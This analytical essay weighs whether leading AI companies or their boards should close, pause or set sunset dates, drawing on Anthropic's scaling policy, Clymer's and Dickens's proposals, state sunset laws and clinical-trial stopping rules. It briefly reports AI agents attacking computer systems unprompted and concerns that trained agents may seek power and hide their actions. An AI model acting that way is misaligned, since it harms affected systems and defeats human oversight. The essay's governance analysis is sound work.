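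5. Therefore, closing one company could reduce the danger from others.

Toner had been working on this idea shortly before the crisis at OpenAI. In October 2023, she and her co-authors published CSET's *Decoding Intentions*, a paper on how governments and AI companies can use costly signals. *Decoding Intentions* said the launch of ChatGPT had led big technology companies to rush out their own products, and contrasted that launch with Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot. Altman told Toner that she had harmed OpenAI by criticising it in public, then tried to persuade other directors to remove her, according to people the Journal interviewed.

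The theory distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. A sunk cost is a loss that the sender takes immediately and can't recover, and closing a company is an extreme example. "Tying hands" means making a commitment that harms the sender only if the sender breaks it. CSET gives public promises to test AI models as an example. A board that promised to close its company under certain conditions would be tying its hands, and the smaller the penalty for breaking the promise, the less convincing it would be. The uncertainty over whether OpenAI still stands by its promise to assist a safer rival suggests that the penalty may be small.

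### The proposal to shut down now

Michael Dickens, who writes about AI risk, argued in June 2026 that one of the leading AI companies, no matter which, should close and explain that it doesn't know how to make powerful AI safe. Dickens was answering the common claim that stopping is pointless because someone else will build the same thing. Dickens thinks governments would find it hard to ignore a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars announcing that its own product might lead to human extinction. Other developers might respond too. By Dickens's count, at least three have said roughly that they would prefer to go slower but can't while their rivals race ahead, and a closure would show them that one rival had stopped.

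Dickens argues that closing would be better than racing ahead while doing some safety research on the side, but doesn't expect any company to close, or expect one closure to be enough to bring about good regulation. Making only this comparison is easier to defend, but Dickens has to show both that the existing strategy is bad and that closing would have some effect.

Readers of the essay thought the public might take a closure as an excuse. Some said people would assume that the company had realised it couldn't win, or that the AI bubble had begun to burst and a loss-making business had found a flattering way to leave. This is a good objection to the second step of the signalling argument, because a failing company gives up very little when it closes, so a company that was bluffing could close too. One reader thought the public would take only OpenAI or Anthropic at its word. Even then, some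 of the audience may be confused, as CSET warned about costly signals in general.

A company could make the excuse less plausible by closing while its sales were growing and investors were still offering it money. It could also publish its evidence of danger, which would help with another weakness in the argument. A costly signal shows only that the directors are sincere, and they could still be wrong. One of Dickens's readers imagined a rival chief executive telling investors the day after the closure that AI had become so powerful that a competitor had shut itself down, and that his own company had a new technique for doing the work safely. Governments would need some reason to believe the company that closed rather than the one still selling.

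There is little precedent for such a closure. A reader asked whether any tobacco company had closed once people knew that smoking was harmful, and nobody in the discussion could name one. The nearest example they found was Patagonia, a clothing company that is still in business but whose owners gave nearly all of its stock to a nonprofit that fights climate change.

### Closing, or spending everything on safety

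Dickens also considered the objection that if the most careful developer closes, its safety research stops while less careful developers carry on. Dickens replied that companies' safety research isn't doing much to reduce the risk of AI taking control from people, so the world would lose little. As an alternative, Dickens suggested that the company stop building better models and spend all its remaining money on safety research and on getting developers to coordinate. It could study existing models and negotiate access to its rivals' newer ones.

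For a company with a lot of cash, leaving the race and spending the money on research looks better than closing at once. The cash would pay for a great deal of research, and stockholders would lose at least as much as if the company closed, so outsiders would have similar grounds to think the company sincere. They might suspect that it planned to return to the race, because it would still have its staff, computers and models. The directors could address that suspicion by giving up the means to restart, for example by destroying the unreleased models, but this would make some of the research harder.

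The company's debts are a more practical obstacle. Anthropic, for instance, could not hand its cash to safety researchers, because it has promised its computing suppliers several times as much cash as it holds. A company that wanted to keep this option would have to limit such commitments years in advance.

The choice also depends on how much safety research achieves. If a lack of money and staff is holding it back, the alternative is clearly better than an immediate closure. If developers move too fast to use the research, a public shock might be worth more than several more years of results. Dickens leans towards the second view, but the essay gives little evidence for it beyond the companies' complaints about competitive pressure.

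### Clymer's "self-destruction"

A more detailed plan treats the end of a company's leading position as one option among several. Joshua Clymer's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025) is written for an imaginary developer called Magma, which is within a few months of the most advanced AI companies and cares only about preventing extreme catastrophes, such as AI systems or a small group of people overthrowing democratic governments. Clymer describes three outcomes at which Magma might aim:

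- It could automate its own research safely, so that trustworthy AI systems take over from its human researchers.
- It could join other developers in a long coordinated pause.
- It could undergo "self-destruction", which means that it slows down alone and lets its rivals decisively overtake it.

Magma could self-destruct without dissolving. It could keep its staff and computers and put them to work on safety. Among the decisions an oversight body can make, this would count as pausing training or ending a programme, though it might lead to a wind-down if customers left.

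Clymer's advice on choosing between the outcomes applies once AI has made AI software research more than about three times as fast. If a coordinated pause is plausible, Magma should always choose it. If a pause is unlikely and rivals are not about to pull far ahead of Magma, it should aim for automated research. It should choose self-destruction only if a pause is unlikely and it expects rivals to overtake it decisively, and it should then spend much more on safety. Clymer holds the last two rules only weakly.

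The reasoning is about when Magma has the most influence. A company near the front can keep doing useful safety research and acquiring computing power, and in Clymer's view it can "always self-destruct later". A company six months behind may have only a few months before the leader hands its research over to AI systems. Outsiders could do little to affect the result after that, so the trailing company should use its influence before then.

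Before research reaches that speed, Clymer recommends that Magma scale up its AI about as fast as it can, with safety preparations slowing it by no more than about 5 per cent. Clymer argues that the earlier systems are probably too weak to cause an extreme catastrophe, and that other developers probably wouldn't slow down if Magma did. Scaling quickly would also bring Magma money, computing power and public influence. Clymer accepts that it adds to competitive pressure and makes Magma's warnings less credible.

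The plan therefore depends heavily on Magma still being able to stop after years of growth. It is doubtful that a real company could. The investors and suppliers who make fast scaling possible gain votes and contracts, so a board that follows the first half of Clymer's plan may lose the power to carry out the second half.

Clymer's conditions are also hard to reconcile with the signalling argument. A closure is most convincing when the company is ahead, but Clymer advises self-destruction when it is behind, which is when the public is most likely to see an excuse. Clymer answers that a lagging company that calls for restraint while still racing will look as if it wants to slow the leader and catch up, and that stopping at least removes that suspicion. One commenter on the plan thought that Anthropic, xAI or DeepSeek would be ignored if they shut down while behind. The same commenter put the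 chance that the most important actors would listen to OpenAI, then in the lead, at perhaps 15 per cent, especially if it could demonstrate the danger. These are guesses, but the difficulty is real, because the companies whose closure would be most persuasive also have the most to lose by closing.

Dickens and Clymer differ mainly over how hard it is to make AI safe. Clymer assumes that Magma is uncertain about this, and says that shutting everything down immediately is most promising if the problem is very hard, which Dickens thinks it probably is. A board that shared Dickens's view would have little reason to wait until its company fell behind.

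### Who would know that the time had come

Dickens asks three questions of people who think a careful company should close one day but not yet: under what conditions should it close, how will anyone know those conditions have been met, and why think the company will follow through?

Clymer's conditions partly answer the first question, but an oversight body would find them hard to apply. Clymer calls the threefold speed-up a "fairly arbitrary" figure, chosen to be concrete. The company's researchers would notice the speed-up first, and they could disagree about how to measure it. To judge whether a rival is about to pull decisively ahead, the body would need to know about the rival's secret models. Whether a coordinated pause is plausible depends on other companies and governments, which may not know whether they would agree to one until someone proposes it.

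Dickens's condition, that the company doesn't know how to make its product safe, depends less on rivals. But the directors would have to learn this from the people making the product, and Toner says that OpenAI's old board could not rely on them to tell it what it needed to know. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said in a remark that Marcus quotes. One critic objected that programmers could already use the underlying model, and Marcus replied that the consumer product was a different matter. Toner also said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes, so the directors could hardly tell how well these were working. If she is right, the board could have been willing to close OpenAI and still have failed to recognize when it should, because it lacked independent access to the company's tests and the staff who ran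 them.

Toner's experience also left her pessimistic about the third question. In 2024, she and Tasha McCauley, who had also helped dismiss Altman as a director, wrote that self-governance like OpenAI's "will not suffice", however favourable the conditions, according to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*. Within a year of defending a board's right to let its company fail, Toner no longer trusted such boards to hold a company to its mission by themselves.

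## The case for carrying on because others will

The people Dickens was answering make the replacement argument that if one developer stops, others will do the same work, perhaps less carefully. Almost any company could use this as an excuse, but the argument is stronger for a developer that really is more careful than its rivals. If that developer stops, it gives up its safety research, its influence on rules and its place among the few companies with the most advanced systems, while everyone else's systems stay as dangerous as before.

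### What a careful developer would give up

Anthropic's founders started the company on this theory. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that they expected the world to be at less risk with a carefully run AI company than without one. He calls the method a "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes safety techniques that rivals can adopt, and its reports on risk help the public oversee the industry. Amodei also asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. Once a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

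Amodei admits that setting a good example works best for the leading company, and that a leading company speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad trade, because Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and even Anthropic's standard of safety is "woefully inadequate". Amodei accepts that a company can also set a good example from second place, though he thinks it has less influence there. The argument therefore supports staying in business more strongly than it supports staying in the lead.

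Many people who make the replacement argument would like AI development to slow down if everyone slows down together. On 4 June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily stop the most advanced work. It added that without a global mechanism, companies and governments would have to make difficult safety decisions under competitive pressure. IGP, a research group on internet governance, quoted the post and replied that a global pause would not work, because governments that complied could not enforce it on powerful governments that refused. If IGP is right, a company that will slow down only when its rivals do will never slow down.

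The next month, employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that had 1,171 signatures by 29 July. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they did not commit their employers to anything. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

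Amodei (2026) set out a plan that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He was worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and about an incident involving OpenAI in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Under his plan, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, because the other steps require others to act. Amodei added that pacing does not mean halting training. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's prospectus took the same position in October, saying that the company would accept evaluators but that the rest had to apply to the whole industry.

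A month later, Anthropic did slow down a little on its own. It delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and the model's alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches human values and intentions). Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He still considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe AI is possible. He wrote that "we would stop" if Anthropic ever ceased to believe safe AI was possible.

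### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic used to promise more in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. The first version, from September 2023, committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The October 2024 version had more flexible tests but kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The commitment did not depend on what rivals did. However, Anthropic could always rewrite the policy, and it did so in February 2026.

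The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July justifies the change with the replacement argument. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace for everyone, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet. PC Gamer reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

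Anthropic's promises now depend on how far along its rivals are. The promises mostly concern "highly capable" models, which could replace all of Anthropic's own researchers at a competitive cost or would roughly double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
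| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | To match or exceed their protections, and delay until it can |
| A competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy as cheaply | To try hard to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| It is in a close race with at least one careless competitor | No delay, though it would "strongly consider pausing" |

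The last row is the important one because the replacement argument is about that situation. It also falls in a gap between the two companies' promises, since neither has promised to stop if they are level. OpenAI promises in its charter to help a safer rival only if the rival is ahead, and Anthropic promises to hold back alone only if it is well ahead.

Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it was better for Anthropic to give up its commitments openly than to break them silently. But he objected that the company now relies on arguments that it finds reasonable.

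The policy does give Anthropic's oversight body a part in judging one of those arguments. Normally, the chief executive and a senior safety officer approve the company's risk reports and decide whether to go ahead. But both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report when a decision to go ahead rests largely on "marginal risk analysis", the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger that other developers' systems pose anyway. That report must compare Anthropic with its competitors, explain any benefits of continuing, and describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

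This gives the trustees something close to a veto, though risk reports do not normally need their approval. Their power is limited because the board can change the policy after only consulting them. Still, a trustee who wants to question the replacement argument has a formal opportunity to do so.

### Christiano's reasons for joining OpenAI's board

Individual overseers face a smaller version of the same choice. Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee in September 2026, although he thinks the industry in general, including OpenAI, is not currently on track to reduce the risk of losing control over AI to an acceptable level. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 per cent in the next year and 15 per cent in the next three. He thinks that AI could soon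 automate AI research and improve very rapidly as a result, and that the way developers train AI agents could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing.

He joined because he believes OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion". He thinks reaching an acceptable level of risk would take national and international coordination, but one developer can do a good deal by itself. It can improve its protections, slow down when necessary, publish evidence about the risk and work on shared standards. He hoped to contribute expertise to the committee, and said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

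Christiano's argument is about whether he should join OpenAI, not whether OpenAI should carry on because others would, so it isn't quite the replacement argument. He could think the world would be safer without OpenAI and still be right to join, because OpenAI was going to continue with or without him. An overseer can be almost certain that the project will continue without them, much more certain than a company deciding whether to close can be about what its rivals would do.

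Christiano's case depends on what the committee can change. Its clearest power is to halt releases, but the danger he describes could arise inside the company before any release, while AI systems are doing the research. An overseer who stays to do good may also find a reason to stay every year. Christiano asks people to judge OpenAI and every other developer by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. He could apply that test to his own position, but he didn't say what result would persuade him to leave.

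### The argument as an inequality

A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) put Anthropic's position into numbers. Suppose things have about an 80 per cent chance of going right if Anthropic builds very powerful AI quickly, and only 60 per cent if somebody else does. Anthropic would then lower the chance of a good outcome by stopping alone. The numbers are invented, and the 20-point gap overstates the benefit of carrying on, because Anthropic might not get there first. If it has one chance in four of being first, carrying on adds only 5 points to the chance of a good outcome. A closure that moved governments to act might add more than that.

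The full comparison has four terms. Each is a number of percentage points on the chance of a catastrophe:

- *a* is the risk the project itself causes, including by making its rivals hurry.
- *s* is the risk it averts elsewhere by continuing, for example through safety research that others copy.
- *g* is the risk averted by the signal of closing, if the closure persuades governments or rivals that the danger is real.
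- *d* is the risk added when the project's staff, customers and technology pass to successors.

Let E be the risk from everyone else, before counting any of these effects. If the project continues, total risk is E + a − s. If it closes, total risk is E + d − g. So closing lowers total risk only if E + d − g is less than E + a − s, which simplifies to:

**a + g > s + d**

E has dropped out, so a board can't decide whether to close just by finding out how dangerous AI is overall, which Christiano puts at 15 per cent. It needs to know how much its own company changes that danger, and in which direction.

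The inequality also implies that a company can't justify continuing just by saying that others will do the work anyway. If successors took over all of the project's work and did it exactly as carefully, d would equal a, the two would cancel, and the board would only have to compare the signal, g, with the safety work, s. The company also has to argue that its successors would be less careful, or that its safety work is worth more than the signal.

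Here are two invented cases that differ in one estimate.

| | All of the work moves to rivals | A quarter of the work moves |
|---|---|---|
| a, risk the project causes | 3 | 3 |
| g, risk averted by the signal | 1 | 1 |
| s, risk averted by continuing | 2 | 2 |
| d, risk added by successors | 4 | 1 |
| Effect of closing on total risk | Up 2 points | Down 1 point |

In both cases, rivals do the work a third more dangerously than the company that closed. If they take over all the work, they add 4 points of risk, compared with the company's 3. If three-quarters of the work ends, because researchers leave the field and customers do without, rivals add only 1 point. With these numbers, closing is right only if less than half of the work moves to rivals. If the signal were strong enough, with g above 3, closing would be right even if all the work moved.

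Nobody has measured any of the four terms. Developers can learn something about a by testing their models, and Anthropic has promised to publish its own assessment of the risk every three to six months, but testing a model can't show how much it has sped up rival developers. Estimating s requires knowing what other companies would have done without Anthropic's example, and Amodei's evidence for that is largely what he has seen in recruiting. No leading AI company has closed, so g and d are guesses, although moratoria in other fields provide some evidence about d.

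Besides closing or carrying on, a company could stop training new models but keep its safety researchers, as Dickens suggested. This might keep much of s while removing much of a. The replacement argument is weaker against this plan than against closing, because the company could still publish research and lobby for rules.

### An argument open to every developer

Suppose five companies each carry on because they believe the other four will. Their beliefs then turn out to be right, even if all five would rather stop. Something like this may already be happening. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who both run competitors of Anthropic, responded favourably to Amodei's September proposal.

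However, the five companies can't each be more careful than the other four. If the least careful one closed, its successors would do the same work more safely, and d would be smaller than a. An oversight body shouldn't accept the replacement argument until it has seen evidence that its company is safer than whoever would take over. The company's managers will probably believe it is safer, but they see their rivals' precautions mostly from the outside.

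People who make the argument generally agree that the companies face a collective problem, and they take it as a reason for rules that bind everyone. Anthropic's promises to match careful competitors are a small attempt at such rules. But Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation in its policy applies. Outside evaluators inside each company could supply some of that information, and Amodei calls them the key step in verifying any promise about pace. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported that the company also plans a policy framework on the speed of AI development.

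This answer seems fair from a company that works hard to bring about the coordination it is waiting for, but it would be worth very little from one that gives it and then lobbies against regulation.

### Who makes the estimate

Karpf objects mainly to who is speaking. When Amodei called for a slower race, Anthropic was winning it, and the company was preparing to sell shares while describing a potential market of $30 trillion. The sale raised $81 billion in November, the most any company had ever raised by going public, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Karpf's objection stands even if Amodei is sincere, because all four terms of the inequality are guesses, and someone who leans slightly towards the convenient answer on each can reverse the result without lying.

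Amodei answers that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. The recent delay is hard to count as a sacrifice. One of StanislavKrym's readers wondered whether Anthropic had just finished the first stage of training on other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages anyway. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, so investors don't seem to have thought the delay would cost them much. Even a real sacrifice would show only that Amodei is sincere.

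A company can answer this objection better if people who don't gain from the result make the estimate. Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company, and its policy lets them request a review of a risk report by outsiders who have no financial interest in it either. This is a real safeguard, but employees draft the report and the chief executive approves it before the trustees see it, so the trustees start from the company's own account of how careful it is compared with other developers.

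### Whether one may take part

A director could accept that closing her AI company would slightly raise total risk, and still think that the company must not build something that might kill a great many people. Suppose a burglar asks a locksmith to open a house, and will hire someone to break down the door if the locksmith refuses. Refusing would leave the owner worse off, but most people would say that the locksmith should still refuse, because he is responsible for what he does himself, whatever others would do.

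One answer is that building AI differs from burglary, which always wrongs somebody, because AI could do enormous good and a careful developer is trying to prevent the harm. Amodei thinks that with the right choices the risks can be very small. People accept dangerous work in surgery and aviation on similar terms. But patients and passengers agree to the risk, and most of the people AI might harm have never been asked.

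An overseer can also answer that she has a duty to a purpose. If the purpose is a result, such as benefit to humanity, then a director who closes the company and leaves humanity at greater risk has avoided personal involvement in the harm but failed the people she was supposed to protect. Anthropic reasons this way in its policy, arguing that what matters to society is the total risk from all developers.

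Amodei's promise to stop if safe AI proved impossible fits awkwardly with that reasoning, since rivals would presumably carry on. He may think there are things a company must not do, no matter who else does them. Or he may think a careful developer has nothing to offer once care no longer works. In that case s would fall to roughly zero, successors would be no more dangerous than Anthropic, and even a weak signal would justify closing. Anthropic's trustees would do well to ask him which he means, because on the first view what rivals would do stops mattering beyond some level of danger, while on the second the company must always consider it.

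## The case for end dates and stopping rules set in advance

Amodei's promise to stop if safe AI proves impossible comes with no date or test. Anthropic's leaders would have to decide when to stop while they were competing with other developers and answering to investors. Some people distrust any decision made in those conditions, however honest the people making it. They want an oversight body to set in advance either a date on which the project ends unless someone renews it or a condition that would end it.

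Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that stock exchanges stop trading when prices reach a level set in advance, so that nobody has to make the decision in a panic. In the United States, a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 share index at most times of the trading day halts trading in all shares for 15 minutes. Even traders who may dislike the rule can't dispute whether the index has fallen that far.

An end date forces a decision even when nothing has gone wrong, which helps if a project is drifting but not if the danger arises two years before that date. A stopping rule can take effect at any time, but only if someone can tell that its condition has been met.

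### Who needs the majority

A sunset clause means that the people who want to continue a project have to win a vote, rather than the people who want to end it. Imagine a board of seven on which three members want to close a company, three want to keep it open and one abstains. If closing takes four votes, the company stays open, but if continuing takes four, the same votes close it.

Reversing the default has a larger effect when several institutions must agree. In most American states, passing a law requires the approval of two legislative chambers and a governor. Suppose each is as likely to oppose an agency as to support it, independently of the others. Without a sunset clause, the agency ends only if all three oppose it, so it has a seven in eight chance of surviving. With a clause, it needs the support of all three, and its chance of surviving falls to one in eight. Real politicians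 don't decide at random, but the example shows how much depends on the default.

A sunset clause could shift power inside an AI company in the same way. Under Delaware law, a company's certificate of incorporation can set a date on which the company ceases to exist, and extending that date takes a board resolution followed by a stockholder vote. If Anthropic's certificate had an end date, the four directors elected by its trust could not only block a dissolution but also close the company by refusing to extend the date, unless the founders and employees overruled the trust.

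Investors would presumably pay less for shares in such a company, and suppliers would hesitate to sign ten-year contracts with it. Someone who worries that a developer's commitments will make it impossible to stop might see both effects as advantages.

Stronger objections are that a sunset clause can end something valuable because renewal is deadlocked or overlooked, and that anyone whose vote is needed for renewal can demand a favour in return. If the clause applies to the oversight body instead of the project, managers who resent the body can also get rid of it by letting it expire.

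Sunset clauses come in two types. Under automatic expiry, a law or body ends on a set date unless someone renews it. Sunset review adds an evaluation before that date, so that the people voting have evidence. McMurtry (2002), in *Federal Sunset Proposals*, a history written for the US Congress, treats the threat of termination and the framework for evaluation as the two basic parts of a sunset law. Some states have removed the threat of termination but still carry out evaluations.

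### What happened when American states tried it

The idea dates back at least to the 1930s, when William O. Douglas, then head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, proposed abolishing every federal agency within ten years of its creation. He thought that otherwise the industries an agency regulated would capture it. Douglas recalled that President Roosevelt "would always roar with delight at that" but never acted on it.

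Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976, after a campaign by the local chapter of Common Cause, a public interest group. By 1982, 36 states had some version of one, but by 1990, 12 of them had stopped using it. According to a survey that McMurtry quotes, the reasons included the cost of reviews, lobbying by interested groups, low public participation and disappointment that agencies weren't being shut down. McMurtry found at least 18 states with active sunset laws in 2002.

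Texas has one of the more successful systems of end dates for government agencies. A state agency there expires on a set date, typically 12 years after its last renewal, unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it. According to the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025), reviewers start by asking whether the state still needs the agency. They also ask whether it duplicates another agency's work, and what federal money the state would lose by abolishing it. The commission, made up of ten legislators and two members of the public, then makes a recommendation. If the legislature doesn't continue an agency, the agency has up to a year to wind down.

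The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission has carried out 603 reviews since 1977, according to its own tally in *Impact of Sunset Reviews*. The state has abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright (about 7 per cent of the reviews). It has abolished another 54 (about 9 per cent) and transferred or consolidated their work. In 2001 the commission was already reporting 44 outright abolitions, two more than it reports now, so the numbers depend on how it classifies an ending.

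In 2025, Texas legislators ended the state's Lottery Commission by declining to pass its renewal bill. They moved the lottery to the state's licensing department under a separate law, so ticket sales could continue.

Texas is not unusual in renewing most of what it reviews. *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) covers 505 reviews in 11 states, about 21 per cent of which ended a board or a law. Most of those endings were in Ohio, which reviews an exceptionally large number of small boards and ad hoc committees. Without Ohio, the figure was about 11 per cent. Alaska renewed all 17 bodies it reviewed.

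The number of agencies abolished probably understates what these laws achieve. An agency that might expire has a good reason to accept reforms, and the Texas legislature has enacted 80 per cent of the commission's recommendations since 2001. An AI company's overseers might want that leverage even if they never expected to let a project expire. But an end date may not close a project its managers want to keep, since most agencies, at least outside Ohio, survive their reviews.

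The federal government's time limit on advisory committees seems to have even less effect. Since 1972, the U.S. Code has ended a committee after two years unless the president or the official who created it renews it, or another law gives it a different term. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Axes Expert Panels at Historic Clip, Defying Agency Advice* reports that there have been about 1,000 committees, and that since 1997 an average of 39 a year have ended while 47 have started. If none were renewed, hundreds would end every year. Renewal takes very little effort, and the official who decides is often the one who wanted the committee.

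Far more committees ended once a president wanted to end them. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Axes Expert Panels at Historic Clip* (2025) reported that the Trump administration had cut about 160 committees, almost a third against the advice of the agencies that oversaw them.

### How long agencies last

The case for end dates rests partly on a belief that public bodies almost never end without them, but the evidence for this is mixed. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), Herbert Kaufman compared lists of American federal agencies from 1923 and 1973 and found that only 27 had disappeared. In *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), Lewis found that most federal agencies founded since 1946 had ended by 1997.

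| Study | Agencies in the sample | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | 175 that existed in 1923, all in executive departments | 27 by 1973, or 15% |
| Lewis | 426 founded between 1946 and 1997, in or outside departments | 251 by the end of 1997, or 59% |

Lewis's paper gives the second figure as 62 per cent, but 251 out of 426 is 59 per cent. It also compares Kaufman's 27 endings with a total of 421 agencies, which would be only 6 per cent. That total includes 246 agencies that were founded after 1923 and still existed in 1973, so they could not have counted as endings.

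The two studies disagree mainly because of which agencies they left out. Kaufman's method missed short-lived agencies, such as one founded in 1933 and abolished in 1945, which would appear on neither of his lists. The older agencies he counted had already survived the years when they were most likely to be abolished. He also looked only at agencies inside executive departments, which may be less likely to be abolished than independent ones.

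Some of the gap may come from how studies define an ending. Lewis treated an agency as terminated if it had changed its name, location and functions, even if some staff and work carried on elsewhere. *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations* (Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll, 2017) reviewed twelve studies of this kind and found that their definitions differed too much for the results to be combined. Some researchers count a change of name as a termination, while others count only complete disbandment.

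Lewis's study is the better guide to whether agencies end, but the reasons it gives are not very reassuring. An agency's yearly risk of ending was about 67 per cent higher under a president whose party had not held the presidency when the agency was founded. Agencies often ended because their opponents had gained power, which is a poor substitute for someone deciding that an agency no longer served its purpose. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, found that the risk peaks about five years after an agency starts work. An end date may therefore be most useful for older bodies, because the period when their critics were most likely to abolish them has passed.

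Two studies offer some direct evidence on whether end dates shorten agencies' lives. In Lewis's main analysis, agencies designed to be temporary were three to four times as likely as others to end in any given year. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, looked at 63 federal organisations created in Roosevelt's first term, 11 of which had sunset clauses. Those 11 lasted 22 years on average, compared with 30 for the rest, but the difference in risk of ending was not statistically significant. With only 11 such cases, the study's estimates are compatible both with no effect and with one as large as Lewis found.

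Even organisations with a sunset clause could last two decades. Boin and colleagues suggest that a clause might protect an organisation for a while, because its opponents see no point in attacking something due to end anyway. Its staff can use that time to make themselves indispensable.

### AI bodies that ended on schedule

At least two public bodies concerned with AI have finished on schedule. The US Congress created one of them, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, in 2018. The commission delivered its final report in March 2021 and closed that October. Its chairman, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, then founded a private organisation to continue its work, with the commission's former executive director in charge.

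The UN Secretary-General appointed a High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023. The body completed its task in September 2024, when it published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. The report's recommendations included an international scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly established the following year.

These are good examples of temporary bodies, but they are weak evidence about whether an AI company would close on time. Each had a report to write, and neither controlled a project. Their members had other careers to go back to, and nobody had invested billions of dollars in either body. Lewis left advisory bodies out of his count, but Colorado does review them. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *The Sunset Process*, a new advisory committee lasts at most ten years unless the legislature continues it, though after the first review legislators may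 keep it indefinitely.

### How a clinical trial decides to stop

Medicine has the most developed stopping rules. A clinical trial randomly assigns patients to a treatment or an alternative, often a placebo, and may follow them for years. If the treatment is killing people, or saving so many that it would be wrong to withhold it from the others, someone needs to notice before the trial is due to end. The doctors running the trial often can't, because neither they nor the patients know who is receiving the treatment.

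The trial's sponsor therefore appoints a data and safety monitoring board, usually made up of doctors and at least one statistician who have no stake in the result. The board periodically reviews the results for each group and advises the sponsor whether to continue, change or stop the trial. It may recommend stopping because the treatment is harmful, because it clearly works or because the trial no longer has a realistic chance of answering its question. The board's recommendations are usually not binding, but a sponsor who ignored a warning of harm would have to explain that decision to regulators and hospital ethics committees.

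The board agrees on its rules before it sees any results. This protects its decisions from members' own hopes and from pressure by a sponsor that has spent heavily on the drug. There is also a mathematical reason to set the rules in advance.

Researchers often express the difference between two groups as z, the observed difference divided by its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance. If the treatment has no effect, z will be above 1.96 or below −1.96 in about 5 per cent of trials. A researcher who uses those thresholds and looks at the results only once, at the end, will therefore wrongly find an effect in about 5 per cent of such trials.

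Now suppose a board looks five times, after each fifth of the data arrives, and stops whenever z passes 1.96 in either direction. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 that the chance of at least one false alarm is then about 14 per cent. Five independent looks would give a higher figure, 1 − 0.95⁵ or about 23 per cent, but these looks are not independent because each includes all the earlier data. With ten looks the chance rises to 19 per cent, and a board that kept looking for ever would be certain to get a false alarm eventually.

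Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a widely used correction in 1979. Let X₁ to X₅ be the standardised differences in each separate fifth of the data. If the treatment does nothing, each is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. After k looks, the running total is X₁ + … + Xₖ, and z is that total divided by √k. Their rule is to stop if the running total is ever further from zero than a fixed limit. For five looks and an overall false alarm rate of 5 per cent, the limit is 4.56, so the threshold for z at look k is 4.56/√k.

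| Look | Data collected | Stop if z is beyond | Chance of this at one look if the treatment does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | ±4.56 | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 40% | ±3.23 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 60% | ±2.63 | 0.84% |
| 4 | 80% | ±2.28 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 100% | ±2.04 | 4.1% |

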